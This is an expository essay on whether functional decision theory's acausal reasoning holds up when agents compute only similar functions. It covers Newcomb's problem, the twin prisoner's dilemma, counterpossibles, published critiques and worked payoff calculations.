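# Does functional decision theory's acausal influence survive computational limits?

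## What does functional decision theory say about agents that run the same algorithm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. In most versions, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should treat each act as evidence about the outcome and choose the one with the best expected outcome given that evidence.

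EDT and CDT evaluate smoking differently if a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the quantity an EDT agent uses as E(U | A = a), the average utility U among people who in fact do a. The average for smokers therefore includes the harm the gene does. A CDT agent uses E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everybody do a, which would leave their genes unchanged. Statisticians call the first operation conditioning and the second intervening, and often write an intervention as do(a), a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

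*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would be best, given everything that depends on that output. A decision function is a fixed mathematical rule that takes beliefs and goals as inputs and selects an action, and the same rule can run in more than one place. If somebody else runs it on the same inputs, an FDT agent chooses as though she were settling both decisions at once, even when no signal can pass between the two agents. Acausal influence is the difference that a choice supposedly makes to something it has no causal effect on.

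### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to publish the standard test case, in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already left. Should the agent take only B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing")?

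An EDT agent chooses the act that would be better news, so she one-boxes. If she one-boxes, B is 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing here, evidently by mistake, since they give $990,000 for the same calculation under FDT.)

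A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in the box or already missing. Whatever probability she gives to a full box, taking box A as well adds $1,000. So she takes both boxes, and since the predictor could follow this reasoning too, she usually gets $1,000.

The FDT agent one-boxes on the same figures as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The predictor made her forecast by modelling how the agent decides, so the forecast depends on what the agent's decision function outputs. Whether an agent has a cancer gene does not depend on any such model. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes and also smokes, if the agent enjoys smoking and it does no harm itself, whereas the simplest kind of EDT agent one-boxes and abstains.

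Yudkowsky and Soares eventually call the smoking case badly confused, because it needs agents who do not know their own desires, and they rely more on a blackmail case. In that case, an honest and accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: her house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites, which will cost her $1,000,000, and she will refuse to pay. Among people who get the letter, those who pay have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. FDT therefore differs from EDT, although the two give the same advice when box B is opaque and in the twin dilemma described below.

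Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He argues for taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people. He makes an exception for near-perfect prediction, which he argues would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, he says, the participant could then not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. He thinks even CDT would then recommend taking one box, because her choice might be the simulated one that determines whether the box is filled.

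### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 and Albert W. Tucker gave it its name, according to *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). Two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is the one-shot game between two agents who reason in the same way, know that they do, and cannot communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares give it these payoffs:

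| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent defects because her choice has no causal effect on her twin's, and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

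The FDT agent also cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares have her begin: "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning—this one." If that reasoning ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it ends in defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. She prefers the first outcome, so she cooperates.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Each can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. The other prisoner acts as the predictor, since the best way to forecast what someone will do is to put a replica of him in the same predicament and watch. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, though often a poor one. Neal doubts that the parallel with the standard Newcomb problem is so close, but he too would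 defect.

Lewis would defect even against a partner he was certain would choose as he did. He reasoned that the partner will cooperate or not regardless of what he himself does. His position is coherent, and it separates the question of whether the two agents will decide alike from the question of whether one agent's decision makes a difference to the other's. The word "twin" tends to blur these questions. Lewis answered yes to the first, for good enough replicas, and no to the second. For FDT to recommend cooperation as its proponents intend, the answer to the second must also be yes, in some non-causal sense of "makes a difference".

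### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use two pocket calculators to explain a relation they call subjunctive dependence. The calculators have different designs and are on opposite sides of the globe, but each is computing 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both display 7336, though neither affects the other. They agree because both compute the same sum, and Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the behaviour of both calculators subjunctively depends on that function.

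Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without a common cause, even though any two on Earth share a good deal of history. In their example, a calculator built by humans would agree with one built on the other side of the universe by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that several implementations of one function have identical results for logical rather than causal reasons.

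Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Now suppose that her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Had the scribe bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. A coincidental correlation like this is not subjunctive dependence, and an FDT agent ignores it when she weighs her options.

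The example easily answers the first of Lewis's two questions, since the calculators clearly agree. It helps less with the second, because calculators do not choose, and nobody would say that the one in Paris makes a difference to its alien counterpart. Both depend on a fact of arithmetic. FDT's distinctive step is to give the agent's decision the role that arithmetic plays in the example, so that when she decides, she takes herself to be settling the function's output wherever anything computes it.

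### The formula

The theory's central equation, the fourth in the paper, turns this into a procedure:

> FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E( V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) )

P is the agent's world-model, a probability distribution over everything she has beliefs about, including physical facts and the outputs of mathematical functions. For instance, P has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, ideally with most of its probability on 7336. If P also assigns some probability to other numbers, the agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what she knows but that she has not computed.

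G is a graph whose arrows show what would change if a given variable changed. The arrows stand for only causal links in CDT, but also for logical and mathematical links in FDT. The letter x stands for what the agent has observed, V for the utility of the outcome, and E for the expected value.

The expression in quotation marks (the paper uses underlining) names a variable inside P, here called the decision node, which stands for the output of the agent's own decision function on her own inputs. The agent sets this node to each available action in turn, recomputes everything the arrows of G lead to from it, and leaves the rest unchanged. Then she takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility. The node's name refers to the model that contains it. This apparent circularity is not a problem, because an agent can have a variable for the output of a calculation without yet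 knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

CDT's equation differs from FDT's in two places. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the decision node. A CDT agent also conditions her beliefs on what she has seen, whereas an FDT agent's observations only change which node she intervenes on. Because of the second difference, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even if box B is transparent and she can see the million in it, since the predictor filled the box according to what the function outputs on the input "full box". Yudkowsky and Soares favour a variant in which the agent picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*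 (2023) treats FDT that way for simplicity. The choice between the two versions doesn't affect the twin case.

In the twin case, the graph G has arrows from the decision node to both the agent's act and the twin's act. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, with a payoff of $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, with a payoff of $1,000. All the support for cooperation comes through the arrow to the twin's act, which was already in G before the formula was applied.

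### Supposing the impossible

When an FDT agent asks at the decision node what would follow if her function output "defect", she may well be supposing something logically impossible. If a deterministic function outputs "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so necessarily, and a world where it outputs "defect" on that input is no more possible than one where 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles and have no agreed account of which ones are true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this difficulty is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

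They considered and rejected a variant in which the agent tries to avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I used a different decision function?" The predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses. To keep the forecast consistent with her act, the agent would therefore have to imagine every predictor forecasting as if her real function behaved like some other one, which is again the impossible supposition.

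They have two replies. The first is that mathematicians reason well enough about what would follow if some unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The second is that the agent needs no general theory of the impossible, only answers to narrow questions such as how a given predictor's forecast would change. Soares adds a third reply in an exchange on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky developed the theory. He argues that any deterministic chooser has to imagine several acts although it will perform only one, so once the situation is fully specified, all the others are impossible too. On this view, CDT agents are in no better position, and the dispute is over which impossibilities to imagine.

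That last reply has some force against a critic who objects to impossible suppositions as such, but it doesn't help us work out what follows from them. For physical acts, Pearl's methods let us infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no equivalent for logical arrows. They first write a version of FDT with an operator that makes a logical sentence true and updates everything else to fit. They admit that it is unclear how to define such an operator, so they take the graph G as given instead. They call the question of how to derive it "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". A footnote mentions another possible approach, an evidential variant of FDT in which the agent conditions on the node's output instead of intervening on it. That would need conditional probabilities for false logical sentences, which they had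 not formally defined.

### One function or two?

"My twin will do what I do" can rest on either a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weak claim is that a deterministic function gives one output per input, which is close to a definition and which a CDT agent accepts as readily as anyone. The stronger claim is that two real agents compute the same function on the same input. This is true by stipulation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, but outside the thought experiment someone has to show it, and people disagree about what counts as the same algorithm.

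The formula makes the stronger claim more demanding than it sounds, because the decision node represents FDT *as run on P, G and x*. If two agents both follow FDT exactly but have slightly different world-models, their decision nodes are different variables, and setting one changes the other only if G has an arrow between them.

Two computations can both follow FDT without an arrow connecting them in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example, though they use it for another purpose. In their formal treatment of the smoking problem, the agent might have either of two utility functions, which differ only in that one values smoking at $1,000 and the other at minus $1. They give her a separate decision node for each possibility, and setting the first to "smoke" does not change the probability that the second outputs "smoke". They therefore treat the two computations as independent, even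 though both run FDT on the same graph. That seems right for the smoking problem, where the two would choose differently anyway.

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) sometimes write as if agents who follow the same theory must also run the same algorithm. The introduction to the exchange at MIRI describes two agents who know they are following FDT and cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, because each runs the same decision-making procedure and so is effectively choosing for both. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten voters who must each spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth and who each gain $1,000,000 only if all ten turn up. They write that in a group of FDT agents, each will recognise that the decisions are not independent, and vote. This follows if the ten have matching beliefs and stakes, but if they share only a theory, it needs a further argument that FDT's equation does not contain.

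Yudkowsky and Soares only briefly discuss cases where the match is close but inexact. They write that if the predictor's model has flaws, or the agent is partly random, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". In their calculator example, someone who sees one calculator display 7336 can be fairly sure the other will too, even though a cosmic ray might have struck its circuits. That inference is hard to fault, but a cosmic ray disrupts a computation that would otherwise have been the same, whereas a predictor who uses a simplified model is computing something different throughout. Such a predictor may often agree with the agent without there being any one function that both evaluate. Soares and Levinstein (2017) acknowledge this gap in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the conference version of the 2020 article. They say that a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent should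 still vary with her in the relevant hypotheticals, but that the theory of similarity between algorithms needed to produce this result does not yet exist.

Approximation affects the agents as well as the predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody could solve their equations for a realistic world-model, which would need a variable for every belief. They study the ideal case because they expect bounded versions of their CDT, EDT and FDT agents to show similar strengths and weaknesses relative to one another. They reason that an agent approximating EDT will behave differently from one approximating CDT. That may be true, but it compares agents that follow different theories and leaves open whether two agents that approximate FDT with different shortcuts are still related in the way the twins are.

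### How much dependence does cooperation need?

We can state how strongly two agents' choices must be linked for cooperation to be the better choice. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates if this agent does, and q the probability that the other cooperates if this agent does not. The degree of dependence is p − q. It is 1 for exact twins (p = 1 and q = 0) and 0 for two strangers whose choices are unrelated (p = q).

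The "if" means something different in each of the three theories. An EDT agent conditions on her own act, so p and q differ if her act and the other agent's remain correlated given everything else she knows. A CDT agent intervenes on her act, which does not affect the other agent, so p always equals q. Lewis could therefore be sure that his partner would match his choice and still put the degree of dependence at zero. An agent who follows the FDT formula intervenes on her decision node, so p exceeds q to the extent that her graph connects that node to the other agent's choice.

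With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, cooperating is worth 1,000,000p dollars. Defecting is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000. So cooperation pays when

> p − q > 0.001

Lewis gave an equivalent figure in 1979. He averaged the partner's probability of matching the agent's cooperation and his probability of matching its defection, and found that EDT and CDT disagree once this average exceeds 0.5005. The partner therefore only has to match slightly more often than chance. The threshold is this low only because the agent gives up a thousand dollars for a chance at a million.

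The textbook payoffs are less generous:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | Agent 0, other 5 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 5, other 0 | 1 each |

Cooperating is now worth 3p, and defecting 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Cooperation pays when

> 3p > 1 + 4q

If the other agent is equally likely to match either choice, cooperating is better only when the chance of a match is above five in seven, about 71%. The gap between p and q no longer determines the better choice by itself. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 1.4. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the gap is the same, but cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, because defecting gains more against a partner who often cooperates anyway. Once q reaches one half, cooperating is no better than defecting, even if the partner is certain to return cooperation.

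## When do two agents count as running the same algorithm?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent's choice bears on her twin's because both compute the same function. Several critics reply that there is no settled meaning for two physical agents computing "the same function", and that the meaning of "a similar function" is even less settled.

### Four kinds of sameness

Two programs have the same source code if their text matches character for character. They run the same algorithm if they go through the same steps, even if their source code differs. For example, two programs might add up a list of numbers in the same way, but one names its running total "sum" and the other names it "total".

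Different algorithms can compute the same mathematical function, meaning that they return the same output for every input. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both give the same sum for every n, such as 5050 for n = 100, but the first takes far more steps when n is large.

Two programs are the same in the loosest sense if they give the same output on one input. A program that doubles its input and one that squares it both return 4 for the input 2, but they return 6 and 9 for the input 3.

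The two calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares describe have different designs, so FDT cannot require identical code or identical steps. Agreement on one input cannot be enough either, or an FDT agent would have to treat every coincidence as dependence. The remaining criterion is computing the same function, but mathematicians usually identify a function with its table of inputs and outputs, so changing one output gives a different function. An agent who asks what would follow if "this function" gave another output therefore needs something that stays the same while the output changes, such as the procedure behind the table.

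In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek represents a decision algorithm as a function that takes a decision situation and an option and returns the option's expected value. He grants that we may sometimes want a finer notion, on which different algorithms can compute the same function, but sets this aside. His definition still distinguishes some agents who always act alike, since two agents can rank their options identically while assigning them different values.

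### The labels on the decision node

Two agents share a decision node only if their world-models (P), graphs (G) and observations (x) all match. P contains everything the agent believes, so if one agent assigns a 50% chance to rain tomorrow and the other 51%, they have different nodes, even if the weather has no bearing on their game. Observations are almost as hard to match, because twins in a red room and a blue room have seen different things.

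An arrow can still connect different nodes, and an agent can sometimes prove that one should. Suppose she is in a red room and her twin, who runs the same program, is in a blue room. She writes down every step by which her program would reach "cooperate", then swaps "red" and "blue" throughout. If the program treats the colours only as names, the result is a valid record of the same program reaching "cooperate" in the blue room. So if either twin cooperates, both do. This proof needs an exact symmetry, so it doesn't work when the inputs differ in more than names, as a 50% chance of rain differs from a 51% chance.

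In the smoking problem, Yudkowsky and Soares deal with two nearly identical computations. In their formal version, a lesion replaces the gene and determines which of the two utility functions the agent has. If she has the lesion, her act comes from FDT(P_S, G), in which smoking is worth $1,000. Otherwise, it comes from FDT(P_R, G), in which smoking is worth minus $1. She cannot tell which of the two she is running.

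Suppose it is in fact FDT(P_S, G). Let L be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and R the probability that FDT(P_R, G) outputs "smoke". Avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000, and her chance of doing so is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it. In dollars, her two options are worth:

> Smoking: L × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − L) × (990,000 + 1,000R)
>
> Refraining: L × 10,000 + (1 − L) × (990,000 + 1,000R)

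Smoking is better by 1,000L. R has the same value on both lines because setting one node doesn't change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the correct value of R is 0, but the agent can be unsure of this and still make the same decision.

Suppose that FDT(P_R, G) valued smoking at $999. Both computations would then output "smoke" by the same steps, but they would still have separate nodes. The formula doesn't specify whether there should be an arrow between those nodes, so whoever draws the graph has to decide.

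Yudkowsky and Soares use a much looser standard in their informal examples. Their ten voters turn out because each expects the others to "reason symmetrically". In another example, an agent would gain $1,000,000 in utility from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and $1,000 from skipping any one visit. A CDT agent always skips because she doesn't think going today would cause her future selves to go. An FDT agent goes because she reasons that, without "relevant differences" between this week's decision and next week's, she will go next week if she goes now.

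Under the strict formula, however, each week has its own node, because the agent knows the date, remembers how tired she was last time and has made a different number of visits. The argument depends on the word "relevant", and Yudkowsky and Soares do not say which differences count. Evidently the agent's preferences in the smoking problem count and the personal histories of ten voters don't, but most real pairs of agents fall somewhere between these cases.

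### What does the agent suppose?

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed a version of the paper for a journal, reads the theory loosely. On his reading, an FDT agent who considers two-boxing supposes that FDT itself recommends it, and therefore that every FDT agent in history two-boxes. He asks why she should suppose this rather than only that she herself is the kind of agent who takes both boxes.

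In Schwarz's example of what can go wrong, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have the child. Schwarz concludes that in this case FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents.

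A defender of FDT can answer that the father's node had different labels. He held beliefs about a different parent, partner and decade, so his son's decision doesn't determine his. This is a fair answer under the strict formula, but the formula also separates the ten voters, whose beliefs differ too. The defender therefore needs an account of which differences matter that excludes the father but includes the voters. "They all follow FDT" can't be that account, because it is true in both cases.

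Schwarz raises the same difficulty in a more general form. Suppose that FDT outputs B on one problem and C on another. If an agent supposes that it outputs A on the first problem instead, can she still assume that it outputs C on the second? If she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the other output fixed in the smoking problem but let it vary in the gym example.

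He also thinks the impossible supposition is itself a problem. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, everything follows from a false claim about FDT's output. If FDT recommended two-boxing, for example, the opaque box would both be empty and hold a million dollars.

Kocurek replies that the agent may not need to suppose anything impossible. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" has a fixed reading and a flexible one. On the fixed reading, it names the particular function she actually runs, which cannot give a different output. On the flexible reading, it means whichever function she runs in the situation being considered, just as "the winner" can mean whoever wins. She then supposes only that she runs a different function, which is possible. The two readings coincide for an agent who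 is certain that she would run the same function whatever its output. Kocurek thinks humans rarely meet this condition, though an artificial agent with access to its own source code might.

He argues that the flexible reading still supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking problem. For one-boxing, he reasons that the predictor has some reliable sign of how the agent's algorithm behaves, so if the agent had run a different function, the predictor would probably have made a different forecast.

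Kocurek does not discuss twins, and it is much less clear that the flexible reading works for them. A twin in another room is not tracking anybody. If the agent had run a different function, her twin would perhaps have run it too if someone had copied both of them from one template. But if the "twin" is an alien who arrived at the same function independently, it is hard to see why the alien's function would also have been different. The flexible reading therefore avoids the impossible supposition but loses the kind of dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted their calculators to illustrate.

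### The calculator that prints a minus sign

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs. His example is a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it prints a minus sign wherever ours would not and omits it wherever ours would. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then outputs its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm with different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is correct. If he is right, then even when a predictor simulates an agent, it is arbitrary whether the two are running the same algorithm, and so FDT's advice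 is arbitrary too.

He expects a theory of physical computation would not help much, because on most such theories a single system runs many algorithms at once. If some process in the American economy happened to have the same structure as an agent's decision algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined deciding differently.

A reader of one later critique of FDT answered this argument with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. Roughly, Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation only if its parts are causally organised so that they would also have gone through the right states from other starting points. This rules out most accidental matches. The reader counts the two calculators as running one algorithm with different labels. Chalmers's account doesn't fully answer MacAskill, since one system can meet the condition for several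 computations.

Pragmatic FDT, a variant from 2026, gives up on defining sameness in general. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends and works out its expected utility. She then looks for a relabelling that turns her own input-output table into that of some other process. If f is her function and g is the other one, she looks for a reversible translation φ for which

> g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

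She can get g's output by translating g's input into her own terms, applying f and translating the result back. If she finds a likely relabelling, she assumes that her choice of f also sets g. She weights this assumption by the probability that the relabelling is correct, and departs from CDT only if doing so raises her expected utility.

A relabelling that keeps the inputs and flips the sign of the output clearly connects the two calculators, so it no longer matters what the foreign minus sign "really" means. The agent can ignore the economy for a practical reason. To exploit a match, she would have to know which economic events were the inputs and outputs and how they affected her, and nobody has produced such a translation.

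This answers a good part of MacAskill's objection, but two functions that match after relabelling can still produce different decisions. A reverse twin, for example, defects whenever the agent cooperates and cooperates whenever she defects. The relabelling is as simple as the calculator's, and the reverse twin's choice depends on the agent's as much as an ordinary twin's does. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent would get nothing by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting, so she should defect. Relabelling her acts would not change this, because the payoffs determine which physical act counts as cooperating.

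### Predictors who know very little

MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. In his example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. On the natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere statistical pattern and recommends two-boxing. According to MacAskill, Abram Demski suggested in a comment that FDT's proponents could accept this result. MacAskill thinks that would make FDT much less appealing, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

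His next objection is that no sharp line separates a statistical pattern from a prediction. A physical process that makes people one-box and also puts money in the box could be made gradually more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Pragmatic FDT makes the switch less strange. Suppose the agent gives probability r to the hypothesis that the predictor has evaluated her function correctly, and otherwise treats the box's contents as independent of her choice. One-boxing then has an expected gain of 1,000,000r dollars and costs $1,000, whatever the chance that the box is full in the independent case, so she should one-box if r is above one in a thousand. As the process becomes more like a predictor, r can rise smoothly, and the advice changes at the point where the two options are equally good.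 Any theory that maximises expected utility has such thresholds.

This reply works only if there is a fact for r to be the probability of. Someone who denies that there is any fact about which function a process computes will not assign a 0.1% probability to its computing hers. Pragmatic FDT does offer a test, which is to change the inputs and see whether the other process still matches. If the prize in the opaque box fell to $500, the agent would take both boxes, and so would a simulation of her. But she would still be Scottish, so a prediction based only on her nationality would stay the same.

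### Similar agents

Even if we can identify exact matches, most potential partners run algorithms that are only similar. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether the algorithm of an agent's brother, or of an almost exact copy of her, would have given a different output if hers had. He says he understands how likely a similar twin is to cooperate given that he does, but not what further, non-statistical fact about the two algorithms FDT needs.

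He considers two ways of doing without such a fact. The agent could ask what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs a particular act. But this turns FDT into a version of EDT. For example, if the predictor merely checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing, the agent would one-box because doing so would be good news about her genes. Alternatively, she could count only what she would learn about other algorithms. This fails in a modified smoking problem, where the lesion is harmless in itself but some algorithm checks for it and damages the health of everyone who has it. That algorithm's output is correlated with hers, so she stops smoking for no good reason.

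The test of changing the inputs helps with both examples. If someone paid the agent enough to refrain from smoking, her decision would change, but the algorithm that checks for the lesion would give the same answer, because it tracks her lesion and not her decision. So a twin differs physically from a mere correlate, and Bentham's Bulldog is too pessimistic when he writes as if only correlation between final decisions could measure similarity.

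His point about partial matches is stronger. Pragmatic FDT allows a relabelling to cover only some inputs. Two negotiators from the same culture, for example, might respond in the same way to insultingly low offers and otherwise have little in common. But pragmatic FDT has no rule for how wide the range of matching inputs must be. If one input is enough, every coincidence counts, including the doubling program and the squaring program both returning 4 when given 2. If all inputs must match, only exact twins qualify. The right range is presumably in between, wide enough to exclude accidents and narrow enough to admit agents who differ in irrelevant ways.

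Bentham's Bulldog also describes a paradox in which an agent faces someone who was psychologically identical to her until the game, and who defects. It seems she should defect too. But if she does, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. He anticipates the reply that she cannot be running the same algorithm if she bases her choice on the other person's, so he asks what she has most reason to do, whether or not she knows what the other did.

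The paradox arises only if the agents' decisions determine whether they are running the same algorithm. If both follow the same deterministic steps from the same input, their algorithms are the same before either acts, and if one defects, the other will too. If their steps do not determine the outcome, they were never twins in the sense that FDT requires. An agent may not know which case she is in, but her uncertainty does not change whether the algorithms are the same.

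A harder problem for pragmatic FDT is that agents can differ in how well they search for relabellings. Suppose two agents would match perfectly if both noticed the match, but only one does. The one who notices cooperates, while the other falls back on CDT and defects. The relabelling the first agent found was therefore wrong, because the search is part of how each of them decides. Her partner must both resemble her and notice the resemblance, or at least decide as if she had noticed it.

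### Choosing a level of description

Most of these difficulties come from comparing whole agents. Soares has argued that two agents need to share only the fragment of their reasoning that makes the decision. Beliefs about rain then don't matter, as long as the fragment never uses them. In effect, this replaces the large P in the formula with a smaller set of inputs that two people could plausibly share.

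John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, calls his related approach abstraction-first. He would first work out how a simple high-level model can represent a complicated physical system, then ask what an agent's choice controls. Two copies of an agent consist of different atoms, but a high-level model can leave out the atoms and treat both copies' choices as a single decision.

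Both proposals are sensible, and something like them must be right if two physical objects can ever count as running the same algorithm. But both require someone to choose a level of description, and different choices can lead to different advice.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each have $100. Each can send money to the other, and whatever one sends, the other receives three times as much. If neither sends anything, each keeps $100. If both send everything, each ends up with $300. Ann sees this as a Prisoner's Dilemma with two options, sending everything or sending nothing. Ben sees it as a bargaining problem with five options. Here is what happens if Ann sends everything:

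| Ben sends | Ben ends with | Ann ends with | Ben's act, described as "everything or less" | Ben's act, described as "something or nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 | $0 | Defects | Defects |
| $25 | $375 | $75 | Defects | Cooperates |
| $50 | $350 | $150 | Defects | Cooperates |
| $75 | $325 | $225 | Defects | Cooperates |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Suppose Ben thinks Ann will cooperate if and only if he does. If cooperating means sending everything, he gets $300 by cooperating and $100 by defecting, so he sends everything. If cooperating means sending something, he sends $25 and ends up with $375. Ann then has $75, less than if neither had sent anything. If she foresees this, she sends nothing, and Ben is wrong to think she will cooperate if he does.

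Neither description is false. Ben might also suggest that sending at least half counts as cooperating. He would then send $50 and end up with $350, and Ann would have $150, so both would still do better than if they had kept their money. But Ann would prefer the description on which he must send everything, so they now have to bargain over which description to use.

Finding a shared fragment of reasoning doesn't settle whether two agents run the same algorithm either. Ann and Ben may both begin by asking whether they would both gain if both contributed, and both may answer yes. Ann decides on that basis alone, while Ben goes on to ask how much he should contribute, which Ann never considers. They share only the reasoning that leads to "contribute". A shared fragment supports cooperation only if the rest of each agent's reasoning doesn't undo its result.

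Kocurek doubts that one dependency graph would suit every case. He suggests tailoring graphs to particular applications, or letting artificial agents learn which graphs yield the most utility in typical situations. Learning from experience may be the best practical answer, but it makes the choice of description depend on the partners an agent has met. For example, an agent who learned among people who always matched her exactly would do badly with Ben.

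### Different roles

The problem arises even for exact twins if they have different roles. Suppose one twin owns a truck. Lending it would cost her $10 and be worth $100 to her sister. The sister is a carpenter who could repair the truck owner's roof, which would cost the carpenter $20 and be worth $60 to the truck owner. The twins cannot communicate, and each must decide once.

One sees that she owns a truck and the other sees that she is a carpenter, so their observations differ. If the graph has no arrow between their decision nodes, the truck owner expects to lose $10 by helping and the carpenter expects to lose $20, and neither expects to gain anything. Neither helps, although they reason in exactly the same way. The swap that worked for the red and blue rooms fails here because it would also change the costs and benefits.

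The usual repair is to choose one policy for both roles, as in the variant of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares favour. They say that, so far as they can tell, choosing policies instead of single acts matters only in dilemmas with several agents. This is one of those dilemmas. If each twin begins with a world-model in which she is equally likely to have either role, she can compare four policies:

| Policy | Truck owner gets | Carpenter gets | Average |
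|---|---|---|---|
| Help in either role | $50 | $80 | $65 |
| Help only as truck owner | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Help only as carpenter | $60 | −$20 | $20 |
| Never help | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Helping in either role has the highest average, so both twins help. They now share a node because the node is no longer labeled with what they have seen. An FDT agent doesn't revise P when she learns her role, so she keeps to the policy even after she finds out she owns the truck.

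But P and G must still match, and P includes what each twin values. If the truck owner has always known her role and cares only about the truck owner's money, she prefers the policy of helping only as carpenter, which would give her $60. The carpenter prefers helping only as truck owner, which would give her $100. The twins then compute different functions, much like the two versions of the smoker.

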